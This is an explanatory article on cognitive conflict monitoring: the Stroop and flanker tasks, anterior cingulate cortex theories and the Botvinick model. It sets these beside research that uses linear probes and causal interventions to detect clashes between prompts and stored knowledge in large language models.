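# Internal signals of competing answers and self-correction in large language models

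## Competing answers in people and in language models

In psychology, conflict occurs when incompatible answers or responses are active at the same time. The standard example is the word RED in blue ink. A person asked to name the ink colour must say "blue", but years of reading incline them to say "red". Something similar happens in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" Training has made "Paris" the usual answer, but it has also given models a strong tendency to reuse earlier text, which here favours "New York".

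Researchers can detect traces of competing answers in a model's internal activity, measure its uncertainty between answers, and observe some models replacing a wrong answer with a better one. It is much less clear whether the model uses these traces.

The instruction to name the ink determines which answer is right, but the France prompt doesn't indicate whether its false sentence is a mistake, the start of a story or a correction. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, point out that a prompt can correct facts that have changed since a model was trained. For example, a model whose training ended before Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final has the wrong champions in memory. But a model that readily adopts what is in the prompt can also pick up false information that someone has planted there. So the answer alone, whether "New York" or "Paris", doesn't show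 whether control failed or succeeded.

### The Stroop and flanker tasks

The ink-colour task goes back to *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935), in which 100 students named the ink colours of colour words, none printed in its own colour. They took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of a hundred solid squares and 110.3 seconds to name the same colours on a hundred words, an increase of 74 percent. The ink colours interfered much less with reading the words. When seventy undergraduates read the words aloud and ignored the ink, the mismatched colours slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per hundred words compared with black print, which was not a reliable difference.

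Stroop attributed this asymmetry to training, since people have far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. In *The Stroop Effect*, MacLeod reviews evidence against the rival explanation that words interfere because people read them faster than they name colours. When Dunbar and MacLeod turned the words upside down and backwards, people read them more slowly than they named colours, yet the words interfered as much as before. In another experiment, they taught people to call unfamiliar white shapes by colour names. Over several days of practice, the shapes interfered more and more with naming the colour they appeared in. Interference seems to depend on the strength of the pathway from stimulus to response, which grows with practice.

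The flanker task creates conflict using a rule that participants learned only minutes earlier. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which participants see a string of letters and respond only to the middle one, pressing A for X or C and L for B or V. Psychologists call a trial congruent when the relevant and distracting information point to the same answer, as in XXCXX, where every letter corresponds to A. BBCBB is incongruent because the middle letter corresponds to A but its neighbours correspond to L. People respond more slowly on incongruent trials but still get about 93 to 96 percent of them right.

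(Stroop had no congruent trials. The baseline was colour squares, which suggest no competing word at all, whereas many later experiments use words such as RED in red ink. The size of "the Stroop effect" therefore depends on the comparison.)

Responding correctly on an incongruent trial requires cognitive control, the processes that favour goal-relevant information over habitual or distracting responses. *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024) contrasts automatic behaviour, which a stimulus triggers quickly in any context, with controlled behaviour, which depends on the goal. Someone who sees RED in blue ink and says "blue" has followed the instruction to name the ink colour and overridden the more practised response of reading the word.

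### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Hungary is", a model of reasonable size gives "Budapest" a high probability. A program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

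Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. As Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, describe it, each layer changes this vector by adding two things to it. Attention adds information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on the position itself. If we leave out some rescaling steps, the residual stream $h$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

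$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward block. Attention itself consists of many heads that work side by side, each with its own pattern of where to draw information from. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model that researchers often study, has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score $z_t$, called a logit, for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

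$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Because the layers' outputs are added together, one head can raise the score of "Paris" while another raises the score of "New York". Conflict in a language model means that both answers end up with a sizeable probability. A standard transformer runs through the same number of layers for an easy token as for a hard one, so there is no reaction time to measure. This is one reason researchers look at probabilities and activations (the numbers inside the network) instead.

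Researchers can also use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the final conversion to the residual stream of a middle layer to show which answer would lead if the model stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on prompts about capital cities and found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network.

"Paris" comes from stored knowledge, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers set by training. "New York" comes from contextual knowledge, which the prompt or a retrieved document supplies. The same model can give either answer, depending on the prompt. Across 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger ones tend to stay with stored knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.53 with size), but the wording of the question also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, the rate of stored answers differed by 95 percentage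 points between a plain question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The amount of support in the prompt matters too. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that only states that the capital of France is Beijing, and a longer one that also praises Beijing's landmarks and its place in French politics and arts. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of this kind, all 31 models shifted towards the prompt's answer.

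A model can also repeat a false statement without any conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the smaller models in their set could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained nothing misleading. When such a model accepts a false author, it has no stored answer to compete with the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore kept only questions that a model answered correctly when the prompt did not contradict it.

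They also let the models reason in writing before giving an answer after the words "Final answer:". Each token of this reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so the balance between two answers can shift several times during the reasoning. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of reasoning by default. A model may write that the user's claim contradicts what it knows, but that sentence alone does not reveal which internal process produced it.

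### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a model's activations carry some piece of information, researchers often train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that takes an activation vector $x$, multiplies it by a set of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers train the probe on examples with known labels and then test it on new ones. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, questions together with a passage that either supported the model's stored answer or contradicted it. They probed the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the first token of the answer. In the early layers the probe did no better than chance. Around the thirteenth and fourteenth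 layers it told the two kinds of prompt apart with about 90 percent accuracy.

The result means that a signal related to the clash is present and that a very simple probe can recover it. But the researchers built the probe, and the model runs the same way without it. The two sets of prompts also differ in their text, so the probe could in principle respond to some peculiarity of the contradicting passages rather than to the contradiction.

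In a causal intervention, researchers change or remove something inside the model and observe the output. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked the question. They calculated how much each attention head in Pythia-1.4B added to the score of "Warsaw" relative to that of "London", and found a head in layer 15 that consistently favoured the stored answer. They then multiplied that head's contribution by −0.7, reversing its effect. Over nearly 63,000 combinations of country and false capital, the model gave the city from the prompt 88 percent of the time and the stored capital 4 percent. This shows that something the head carries inside the model helps to decide the answer. It is less certain that the head has a fixed role, because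 later work reviewed by Fouilhé and colleagues found that heads can switch between favouring memory and favouring the prompt when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

Much research warns against treating a good probe as a weaker version of the same evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a residual stream can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed with artificial tasks that probes could recover a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a more direct check, in which researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's representations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Erasing a property that a probe could read easily did not always make the predictions much worse.

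*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The experiment split the model's activations into many smaller features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for randomly chosen features. Although this probe detects truth rather than conflict, a conflict probe is the same kind of instrument, and there is no obvious reason why it would rely less on features that have little effect on the output.

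Results can also differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) applied one method to several models and decoded relations between concepts in all of them. The directions the method found had a fairly strong influence on the words predicted by two Llama models, but often a weak one in Qwen3 14B.

The inference also fails in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the positions of the objects, but replacing the activations there changed nothing. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count. An intervention can therefore show that a component affects the answer without showing what information it carries. Multiplying a head by −0.7 may also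 put the model into a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

### A signal of competition and its use

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also intervened on prompts like the one about France. They took an internal state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it back in while the model was reasoning. In Gemma 3 27B, this moved the final scores toward the strengthened answer in 85.4 percent of cases when that answer was false and 66.7 percent when it was true, where chance would give 50 percent. The competing answers therefore help determine what the model finally writes.

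It is still unclear whether anything in the model detects that the answers compete. The model can add up the support for each answer and produce the stronger one without measuring how close they are. Likewise, people's slow responses on incongruent trials could come from the competition between two responses alone. The theory of conflict monitoring holds that a region of the frontal lobes, the anterior cingulate cortex, also measures this competition and signals the need for stronger control. For language models, the question is whether there is a signal of competition separate from the competing answers, and whether the model uses it. This question arises in the study of AI consciousness because *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) proposes as one indicator that an agent has a strong disposition to update its beliefs in line with the monitoring of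 its own processing. A separate indicator, on agency, mentions "flexible responsiveness to competing goals". A probe can help establish whether the signal exists. Showing that the model uses it requires an experiment that alters the signal while leaving the two answers as strong as they were, and finds that the model then handles the competition differently.

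## Conflict monitoring in the anterior cingulate cortex

Cognitive control helps someone say "blue" when asked to name the ink color of the word RED printed in blue, but older theories did not explain how the brain detects that it needs more control. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) argued in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* that without such an explanation, control remains a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in.

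People adjust control as they perform a task. In Stroop experiments, words interfere most on the first one or two trials of a block, and they interfere less when incongruent trials are frequent. After an error, people tend to respond more slowly and more accurately. So some process must assess how well things are going and influence control accordingly. Botvinick and colleagues called this the evaluative side of control, as opposed to the regulative side, which favours relevant information. They proposed that the evaluative side works at least partly by detecting conflict.

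Botvinick and colleagues focused on conflict because the brain runs many processes at once whose pathways cross. People who try to type from dictation while reading a different text aloud do much worse at both, and sometimes type a word they should have said. Many theories hold that a central job of control is to prevent this kind of interference by keeping the pathways apart. If that is right, conflict is a sign that control is too weak. The psychologist Berlyne had already suggested in 1960 that conflict leads people to adjust what they attend to, which reduces the conflict. Botvinick and colleagues turned the idea into simulations and linked it to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

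### The monitoring unit

The simulations use small neural networks that other researchers had built to model particular psychological tasks. Each unit has a level of activation and represents something specific, such as the ink colour red or the spoken response "red". Units excite or inhibit each other through weighted connections. In the Stroop network, the units for ink colours and the units for words both connect to the response units. In Princeton University's computer implementation of this network, *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, the connections to the responses have a strength of 2.5 from words and 1.5 from colours, so words activate the responses more strongly. Two more units represent the tasks of naming the colour and reading the word. The network represents control through the activation of the colour-naming unit, which strengthens the colour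 pathway.

Botvinick and colleagues added one monitoring unit, which takes input from the response units and computes how much conflict there is between them. For this they needed a measure. Berlyne had set out three requirements: conflict should increase with the activation of the competing responses, it should increase with their number, and it should be greatest when they are equally active. Botvinick and colleagues chose a quantity called Hopfield energy, which satisfies all three:

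$$E = -\sum a_i a_j w_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two units, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum runs over the pairs of units in the response layer. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so their weight is negative and the minus sign makes the energy positive.

In an example with two responses, the weight between them is −2, as in the Princeton implementation, and the pair is counted once. If "red" has an activation of 1 and "blue" has 0, the energy is 0 because there is no competition. With activations of 0.9 and 0.1, the energy is 0.18. It rises to 0.5 when both activations are 0.5, even though the total activation is the same. If both are 0.9, the energy is 1.62. Adding a third response to two others, all with activations of 0.5, would create two more competing pairs and triple the energy from 0.5 to 1.5.

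(Berlyne's own measure multiplied entropy, which captures how evenly probability is spread over the alternatives, by their average activation. Botvinick and colleagues preferred energy because it works directly on activations, without first turning them into probabilities.)

In the Stroop network, the monitoring unit was most active on incongruent trials. Reducing the input from the colour-naming unit made energy, the measure of conflict, peak higher on these trials. The theory depends on this result because it means that the amount of conflict carries information about whether control is strong enough. The networks kept their original settings and the same formula was used throughout, so the measure could not be tuned to fit each task.

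### From conflict to control

So far the monitoring unit has no effect on anything. In a second set of simulations, Botvinick and colleagues closed the loop by letting conflict on one trial determine the strength of control on the next:

$$C(t+1) = \lambda C(t) + (1-\lambda)\bigl(\alpha E(t) + \beta\bigr).$$

$C(t)$ is the level of control on trial $t$, and $E(t)$ is the energy summed over that trial. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old level carries over. $\alpha$ determines how strongly conflict affects control, and $\beta$ sets a baseline.

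The flanker network has three attention units, one for the central letter and one for each side. The central unit receives an input of $C$, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3, and each side unit receives $(3-C)/2$. Attention is spread evenly when $C$ is 1, and the central unit receives all the input when $C$ is 3.

For this task the settings were $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 4.41$ and $\beta = 1.08$. Suppose that $C$ is 1 and that the trial just completed was an easy one with an energy of 0.1. (The energies in this example are illustrative.) Then

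$$C(t+1) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (4.41 \times 0.1 + 1.08) \approx 1.26.$$

If the trial had more conflict, with an energy of 0.3, the same calculation gives about 1.70. The central attention unit then receives 1.70 on the next trial, compared with 1.26 after the easy trial, and each side unit receives 0.65 instead of 0.87. The flankers therefore have less influence after the difficult trial. This makes the network faster and more accurate if the next trial is incongruent, but slower if it is congruent, because the flankers would have helped. Gratton, Coles and Donchin had reported the same pattern in people in 1992. Psychologists call this pattern conflict adaptation when they attribute it to increased control.

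The loop can also reduce control. If an easy trial with an energy of 0.1 follows the difficult one, $C$ drops from 1.70 to about 1.61.

In the Stroop network, Botvinick and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which makes control change slowly, so frequent incongruent trials gradually strengthen colour naming, as they do in people. For a simple choice task they used a negative $\alpha$, so that conflict lowered the input that keeps both responses close to being triggered. After an error, the network became slower and more accurate. The simulations show that one type of loop is sufficient to produce three different adjustments, although its three parameters took different values in each task. They do not show whether the brain contains such a loop.

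The signal in this loop carries very little information. It changes the strength of control, but the task instructions have already determined what control should favour, such as the ink colour or the central letter. Botvinick and colleagues left open whether the brain's own signal carries more information. A system that also detected which responses were in conflict could in principle change what control favours as well as its strength.

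They also allowed measures of conflict other than energy. If incompatible units all feed a shared pool of inhibitory units, the pool's activity alone can indicate conflict, because it peaks when several of those units are active together. Another of their examples is a neural network that Pomerleau built in 1992 to steer a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, its output formed a single smooth hump centred on one steering direction. At a fork, each path activated its own direction, so the output no longer resembled a single hump. Pomerleau measured this mismatch and used it to signal that the network needed steering guidance from elsewhere. Conflict monitoring therefore doesn't require anything like an ACC, and engineers can build it into an artificial network.

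### ACC activity during and after conflict

The theory implies that the ACC should respond to conflict even when a person gets the answer right. As Botvinick and colleagues recount, Carter and others from the same group tested this in 1998 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants saw letters one at a time. They had to press one key for an X that came straight after an A, and another key for everything else. Since 70 percent of the trials were an A followed by an X, people came to expect an X after every A and to associate X with the first key. Conflict therefore arose when an A was followed by another letter, or when an X followed a letter other than A. The ACC was more active on both of these trial types than on the others, and the same part of it was also more active on errors. These results counted against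 the view that the region only detects mistakes.

Another experiment varied conflict without using a distractor. People said a verb that went with a given noun, and the ACC was more active when the verb was weakly associated with the noun ("hear" for "bell") than when it was strongly associated ("ring"). A weak associate presumably has to beat more competitors. In the Stroop task, the group found that incongruent trials activated the ACC more when they were rare, which is when people's control is relatively lax. If the ACC itself applied the control, it should have been less active on those trials.

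Botvinick and colleagues argued against the idea that the ACC supplies extra control in the middle of a difficult trial. This would require two control systems, one that prepares in advance and another, involving the ACC, for emergencies, and they knew of no evidence that control can shift that quickly. MacDonald, Cohen and colleagues, in *Dissociating the Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, separated control from monitoring more directly. Before each Stroop trial, they cued people to either name the colour or read the word, then left a long interval for preparation. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobes, was active during preparation, and they found a double dissociation between this region's role in implementing control and the ACC's role in monitoring performance.

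The theory also holds that the ACC's response to conflict leads to stronger control, but in 2001 the evidence for this was indirect. Kerns and colleagues (2004) tested it in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, with 23 people who performed the Stroop task during fMRI. Critics had argued that conflict adaptation in the flanker task was caused by repeated stimuli, so Kerns and colleagues analysed only trials on which neither the colour nor the word repeated. People were still 56 milliseconds faster on incongruent trials that followed an incongruent trial than on those that followed a congruent one. The ACC was also less active on incongruent trials that followed an incongruent trial, as expected if increased control had already reduced the conflict.

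They then sorted pairs of incongruent trials by how fast the second response was. Fast responses tended to follow trials with high ACC activity and came with more activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. ACC activity on one trial also predicted activity in this prefrontal region on the next. This relationship held after they removed variation shared with a task-responsive area in the temporal lobe, so general alertness is unlikely to explain it.

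This is the sequence the theory describes: conflict, then ACC activity, then prefrontal activity, then a smaller effect of the distracting word. But each link is a correlation, and Kerns and colleagues acknowledged that some unidentified region could be driving both the ACC and the prefrontal cortex. They also acknowledged that no study they knew of had shown how detecting conflict leads to stronger control.

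### The brain's response to errors

About a tenth of a second after a person starts to make a wrong response, electrodes on the scalp detect a negative voltage over the middle of the head. Researchers call it the error-related negativity, and localisation studies place its source in or near the ACC. It occurs even when no one tells the person about the mistake. An early explanation was that the brain compares the response it made with the correct one, but this doesn't explain why the person made the wrong response if the correct one was available for comparison.

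In the flanker simulation, random noise sometimes pushes the wrong response over the threshold before the network has finished processing the letters. Processing continues, and the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way. This brief overlap makes the energy peak just after the error. The peak occurs without any comparison of the two responses or a separate error detector.

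Recordings of muscle activity support this account. In a flanker experiment by Gehring and Fencsik, people often corrected a wrong response by pressing with the other hand, and the muscle activity of the two hands overlapped. The brain response coincided with this overlap. When other researchers made people wait two seconds before responding, errors produced no brain response of this kind, presumably because the competition was already over. *The neural basis of error detection* (2004) reproduces the timing of the brain response in further simulations and shows that conflict after a button press is reliable enough to tell errors from correct answers.

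The account does not cover the similar voltage that appears when people see a signal telling them that they have just made an error, since there is no obvious conflict between responses at that point. Because of this finding and the ACC's response to pain, Botvinick and colleagues treated conflict monitoring as one of several related functions of the region. *Conflict monitoring and anterior cingulate cortex* (2004), an update on the theory, acknowledges that its account of errors had run into specific difficulties.

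Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) propose in *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* that the error-related negativity is partly the correction itself. They had 30 people classify letters under time pressure and recorded when they pressed and released each key. Participants held the wrong key more briefly than the right one, as if they were already cancelling the movement. The size and timing of the brain response varied with how long they held the key. If Pfister and colleagues are right, the signal reflects both detecting an error and correcting it, so researchers can't use it as a pure measure of monitoring.

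In *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009) recorded from individual ACC neurons in monkeys doing a task similar to the Stroop task. A warning stimulus affected some neurons more strongly after an error than after a success, and this stronger effect was associated with fewer subsequent errors. Because the result concerns errors, it doesn't show that conflict on correct trials is also followed by fewer errors.

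### General and task-specific signals

The energy of the response layer is a single number that any pair of responses could produce. Badre reviews two recent experiments with human patients that bear on whether signals in the brain are similar. In one, researchers recorded from electrodes inside the brain during three conflict tasks. They could decode whether a trial involved conflict, but a decoder trained on one task did not work on the others.

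Each of those electrodes picks up many cells, which might blur a general signal. The other experiment recorded single neurons in the medial frontal cortex, the wider area that includes the ACC. It used one task with flanker conflict, one in which the position of a stimulus conflicted with the required response, and one with both kinds of conflict. Some neurons responded only to conflict in a particular task, while others responded to one kind of conflict in any task where it occurred. When both kinds were present, the pattern of activity across the neurons was approximately the sum of the patterns for each kind alone.

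Badre concludes that the signals are partly general, and linked more to the source of the conflict than to the task. Signals that differ by source would be useful, because flanker conflict calls for a narrower focus of attention and other kinds of conflict may call for something else. In the 2001 simulations, by contrast, the monitor affects only the strength of control. A language model might also have several versions of a conflict signal, and a probe trained on one kind of conflict could miss the others. Decoding a signal from brain activity doesn't show that the brain uses it, and the same limit applies to probes on language models.

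### Rival accounts of the same activity

The ACC is active in so many tasks that it is hard to say what a burst of activity there means. Several theories also explain the findings above without assuming there is a conflict monitor.

The simplest alternative to the conflict-monitoring explanation is time on task. People take longer on incongruent trials, so perhaps the ACC is active for as long as they are working on a response. In 1998, Paus and others made the related argument that the ACC responds to task difficulty, which they defined by long reaction times and high error rates. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the ACC is also active on errors, which tend to be fast, and on many correct responses, so its activity cannot reflect slowness alone or errors alone. They added that difficulty is vague unless one says what makes a task difficult.

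The reply is sound but limited, and much of the other evidence is less decisive than it looks. Time on task could explain why the ACC was less active on the second of two incongruent trials, since people were also faster on those trials. It could also explain the verb results, since weakly associated verbs may well take longer to find. Kerns and colleagues provide stronger evidence against time on task: they found that high ACC activity came before *fast* responses. Reaction times on neighbouring trials tend to be similar, at least in simple choice tasks, so if ACC activity only reflected a slow response, we would expect another slow response to follow.

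Other theories explain ACC activity in terms of prediction. *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander, 2017) compares more than a dozen models. In one of them, the predicted response-outcome model, the ACC learns which actions and outcomes are likely in each situation, and responds when something unexpected happens or something expected does not. The model reproduces the ACC's responses to conflict, errors and pain. It also accounts for single-cell recordings, which the original conflict theory was not designed to do.

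Surprise complicates the interpretation of the fMRI results. Incongruent Stroop trials activate the ACC more when they are rare, but rare trials are also less expected. The same goes for an A followed by something other than X in Carter's task. An earlier model linked the ACC to the likelihood of error, and experiments found more ACC activity for stimuli that people associated with frequent errors, even without extra conflict. Other studies failed to replicate this, and the model's supporters attributed the failures to differences in how much people dislike risk.

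In *A Rational Analysis of Cognitive Control in a Speeded Discrimination Task*, Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber propose another interpretation, that ACC activity reflects the expected cost of a decision. In their model, people respond at the moment that minimises this cost, which combines the chance of error and the time spent. They simulated a task in which people had to distinguish an X from other letters and one of the two kinds of stimulus was rare. The model has no conflict monitor, yet it closely fitted both reaction times and errors, with correlations of about 0.95 or higher for the effects of the preceding trials. They point out that the existing fMRI data fit their proposal as well as they fit conflict.

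The expected value of control theory is less of a rival to conflict monitoring, since it treats conflict as one input to the ACC's estimate of how much control is worth applying. The estimate also depends on the likely reward, the effort and other considerations, which would explain why the ACC becomes more active when people prepare for a demanding task, before any conflict has occurred. Under this theory, a person could detect a lot of conflict and still decide that the task isn't worth more effort. Vassena and colleagues argued in 2017 that the theory was not yet specific enough to yield falsifiable predictions.

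ACC activity probably rises with conflict in many tasks. It is much less certain that the activity represents conflict, and this will be hard to settle with brain scans of healthy people as long as conflict tends to occur with surprise, effort and slow responses.

### What happens when the ACC is damaged

Botvinick and colleagues also made causal predictions. If the ACC responds to conflict by increasing control, recent damage to it should weaken conflict adaptation in the flanker task, the effect of frequent incongruent trials in the Stroop task, and slowing after errors. Electrically stimulating conflict-sensitive ACC cells should mimic conflict, making an animal more focused or more cautious even though the task has not changed.

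Studies of patients have given mixed results. In *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016) tested three people with damage to the ACC, three with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and two matched controls for each. Participants saw a coloured shape and chose the item that matched it in colour or in shape, depending on the current rule. The rule changed without warning, so they had to work it out from feedback. On low-conflict trials one item matched in both respects, while on high-conflict trials one item matched in colour and another in shape.

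The controls responded faster on a high-conflict trial if the previous trial had also been high in conflict. This effect disappeared in the patients with prefrontal damage but was not significantly reduced in those with ACC damage. Mansouri and colleagues had found the same pattern in monkeys, using the same task and more precisely placed lesions.

This result is evidence against the claim that all conflict adaptation depends on the ACC, but it does not refute it. Each group had only three patients, so the study could easily have missed a moderate impairment. The ACC patients' lesions did not overlap, and one patient's lesion was in a lower part of the region, away from the area that responds to conflict in most fMRI studies. The six patients took part an average of about eleven years after the damage, so their brains had a long time to compensate, whereas the 2001 prediction was about acute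 lesions. The conflict was also between two rules that people had just used, with no strong habit like reading to overcome. Boschin and colleagues limit their conclusion to conflict between abstract rules.

Sheth and colleagues reported in 2012 that neurons in the dorsal (upper) part of the ACC encoded how demanding a task was, and that patients stopped adapting to these demands after surgeons made a small lesion there. But the patients had already done the task once before the operation. In *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015) tested people before and after a dummy treatment and concluded that practice alone may explain why the patients stopped adapting.

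Vassena and colleagues describe one attempt to explain these weak effects, in which Holroyd and Yeung proposed that the ACC selects long, goal-directed sequences of action and keeps people motivated to complete them. On this view, damage would affect persistence in a large task more than adjustment from one trial to the next.

### Five conditions for conflict monitoring

Botvinick and colleagues summarised their theory of the ACC in two claims: it responds to conflict, and its activity affects cognitive control. Each claim has parts that an experiment can establish separately, and the predictions about lesions and stimulation add a causal test. Taken together, they yield five conditions:

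1. Competition: incompatible answers or responses are active at the same time.
2. Signal: some internal state tracks how strong this competition is.
3. Readout: another process in the system reads that state.
4. Adjustment: control changes as a result, so that the system favours goal-relevant information more strongly.
5. Dependence: disturbing the signal disturbs the adjustment.

This list was drawn up for this reference, not by Botvinick and colleagues, and other researchers might divide up the theory differently. The list does not require that conflict be measured as energy, that the signal have a single location, or that there be any awareness of the conflict. Adjustment also does not have to wait until the next trial, although it did in the simulations.

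The first set of simulations shows why readout must be a separate condition. The monitoring unit in those networks tracked conflict accurately, but its output went only to the researchers, much like that of a probe on a language model. The networks met the conditions of competition and signal, but they would have behaved the same without the unit. The unit influenced attention only in the second set.

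The adjustment must also depend on the conflict signal. A person might become more careful after a difficult trial because the trial was surprising or took a long time, while the conflict signal changed at the same time without contributing. Lesion studies are important because they test this dependence, but their results are mixed. The five conditions describe what the theory says the ACC does, but it is not clear that the ACC meets the last one.

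In the flanker simulation, we can test whether control depends on the conflict signal by setting $\alpha$ to 0. The level of control then settles at 1.08 whatever happened on earlier trials. The flankers still activate the wrong response, and the monitoring unit still becomes more active on incongruent trials, but attention no longer narrows afterwards. Weakening the input from the flankers would be a worse test because it would reduce the competition as well as the signal, so any change in behaviour could come from the easier task.

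## Detecting clashes between the prompt and stored knowledge

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of knowledge conflict, following a 2024 survey by Xu and others. As Fouilhé and colleagues summarise them, a context-memory conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts knowledge the model stored in training. A prompt that gives New York as the capital of France creates this kind of conflict. In an inter-context conflict, passages in the prompt contradict each other, for example because a search returned one accurate article and one mistaken one. An intra-memory conflict lies within stored knowledge itself and appears when a model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question.

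A model's stored knowledge can conflict with itself when its training texts disagree. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) studies these conflicts using facts that change over time or that people dispute. A passage in the prompt was less likely to change models' answers about these facts than about other facts, although one might expect unsettled knowledge to be easier to override. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted this resistance more consistently than how well known it was.

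The three kinds of conflict differ in how much of the contradiction is visible in the text. When two passages disagree, a careful reader could find the whole contradiction without knowing anything about the model. When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge, the text contains only one side. When stored knowledge contradicts itself, the prompt can be a plain question containing neither side. The more of the contradiction the text contains, the less a detector that reads activations needs to rely on competing answers to succeed.

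### How to build a conflict probe

Most of the experiments follow similar steps. Zhao and colleagues first ask the model each question without any passage and treat its reply as the stored answer. Asking only once is a rough test because what a model recalls depends heavily on the wording. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) therefore ask each question in three ways and treat a fact as known if any of them produces it.

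The researchers then write two prompts for each question. If the stored answer is Warsaw, one prompt contains a passage that names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, and the other contains a passage that names a different city. The simplest way to make the second passage is to swap the name in the first, as was done for NQSwap, the main dataset in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Alternatively, a language model can write a new passage supporting the false answer. The choice has a large effect on behaviour. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies and attributes the difference in their results to the quality of the evidence. In one, models kept their stored answer 47 percent of the time when the passage had swapped names. In the other, they followed fluent passages 96 percent of the time.

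Next, the researchers save the residual stream at the last position of each prompt at every layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 vectors per prompt. They train a separate linear probe for each layer to tell the contradicting passages from the matching ones. With a purely random split into training and test sets, a probe could do well by recognising the topic, so Brink and colleagues also keep everything from one Wikipedia article in the same set.

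Many studies report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that contradicts the model's stored knowledge higher than a randomly chosen prompt that matches it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The probe learns to predict which passage the experimenter put in the prompt, so this procedure does not measure whether two answers are active.

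### The signal in the middle layers

In Llama 3 8B, the probe begins to succeed around layer 8, peaks at about 90 percent accuracy at layer 14, and then gets slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on what the attention and feed-forward blocks contribute at each layer. Beyond layer 14, these probes do considerably worse than the ones on the residual stream, which suggests that later layers carry the information along without adding to it. They found the same trend in Llama 2 7B.

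They then trained a second probe on only the contradicting prompts to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from its stored knowledge. This probe kept improving until layer 16. The first probe peaks about two layers earlier, so they concluded that the model selects a source after it has detected the conflict.

The order fits that conclusion but gives it little support. Information about the passage has to reach the residual stream before the passage can influence the answer, so a probe that only recognised odd passages would also peak early. Even if the model detects the conflict first, the detection may not affect its answer.

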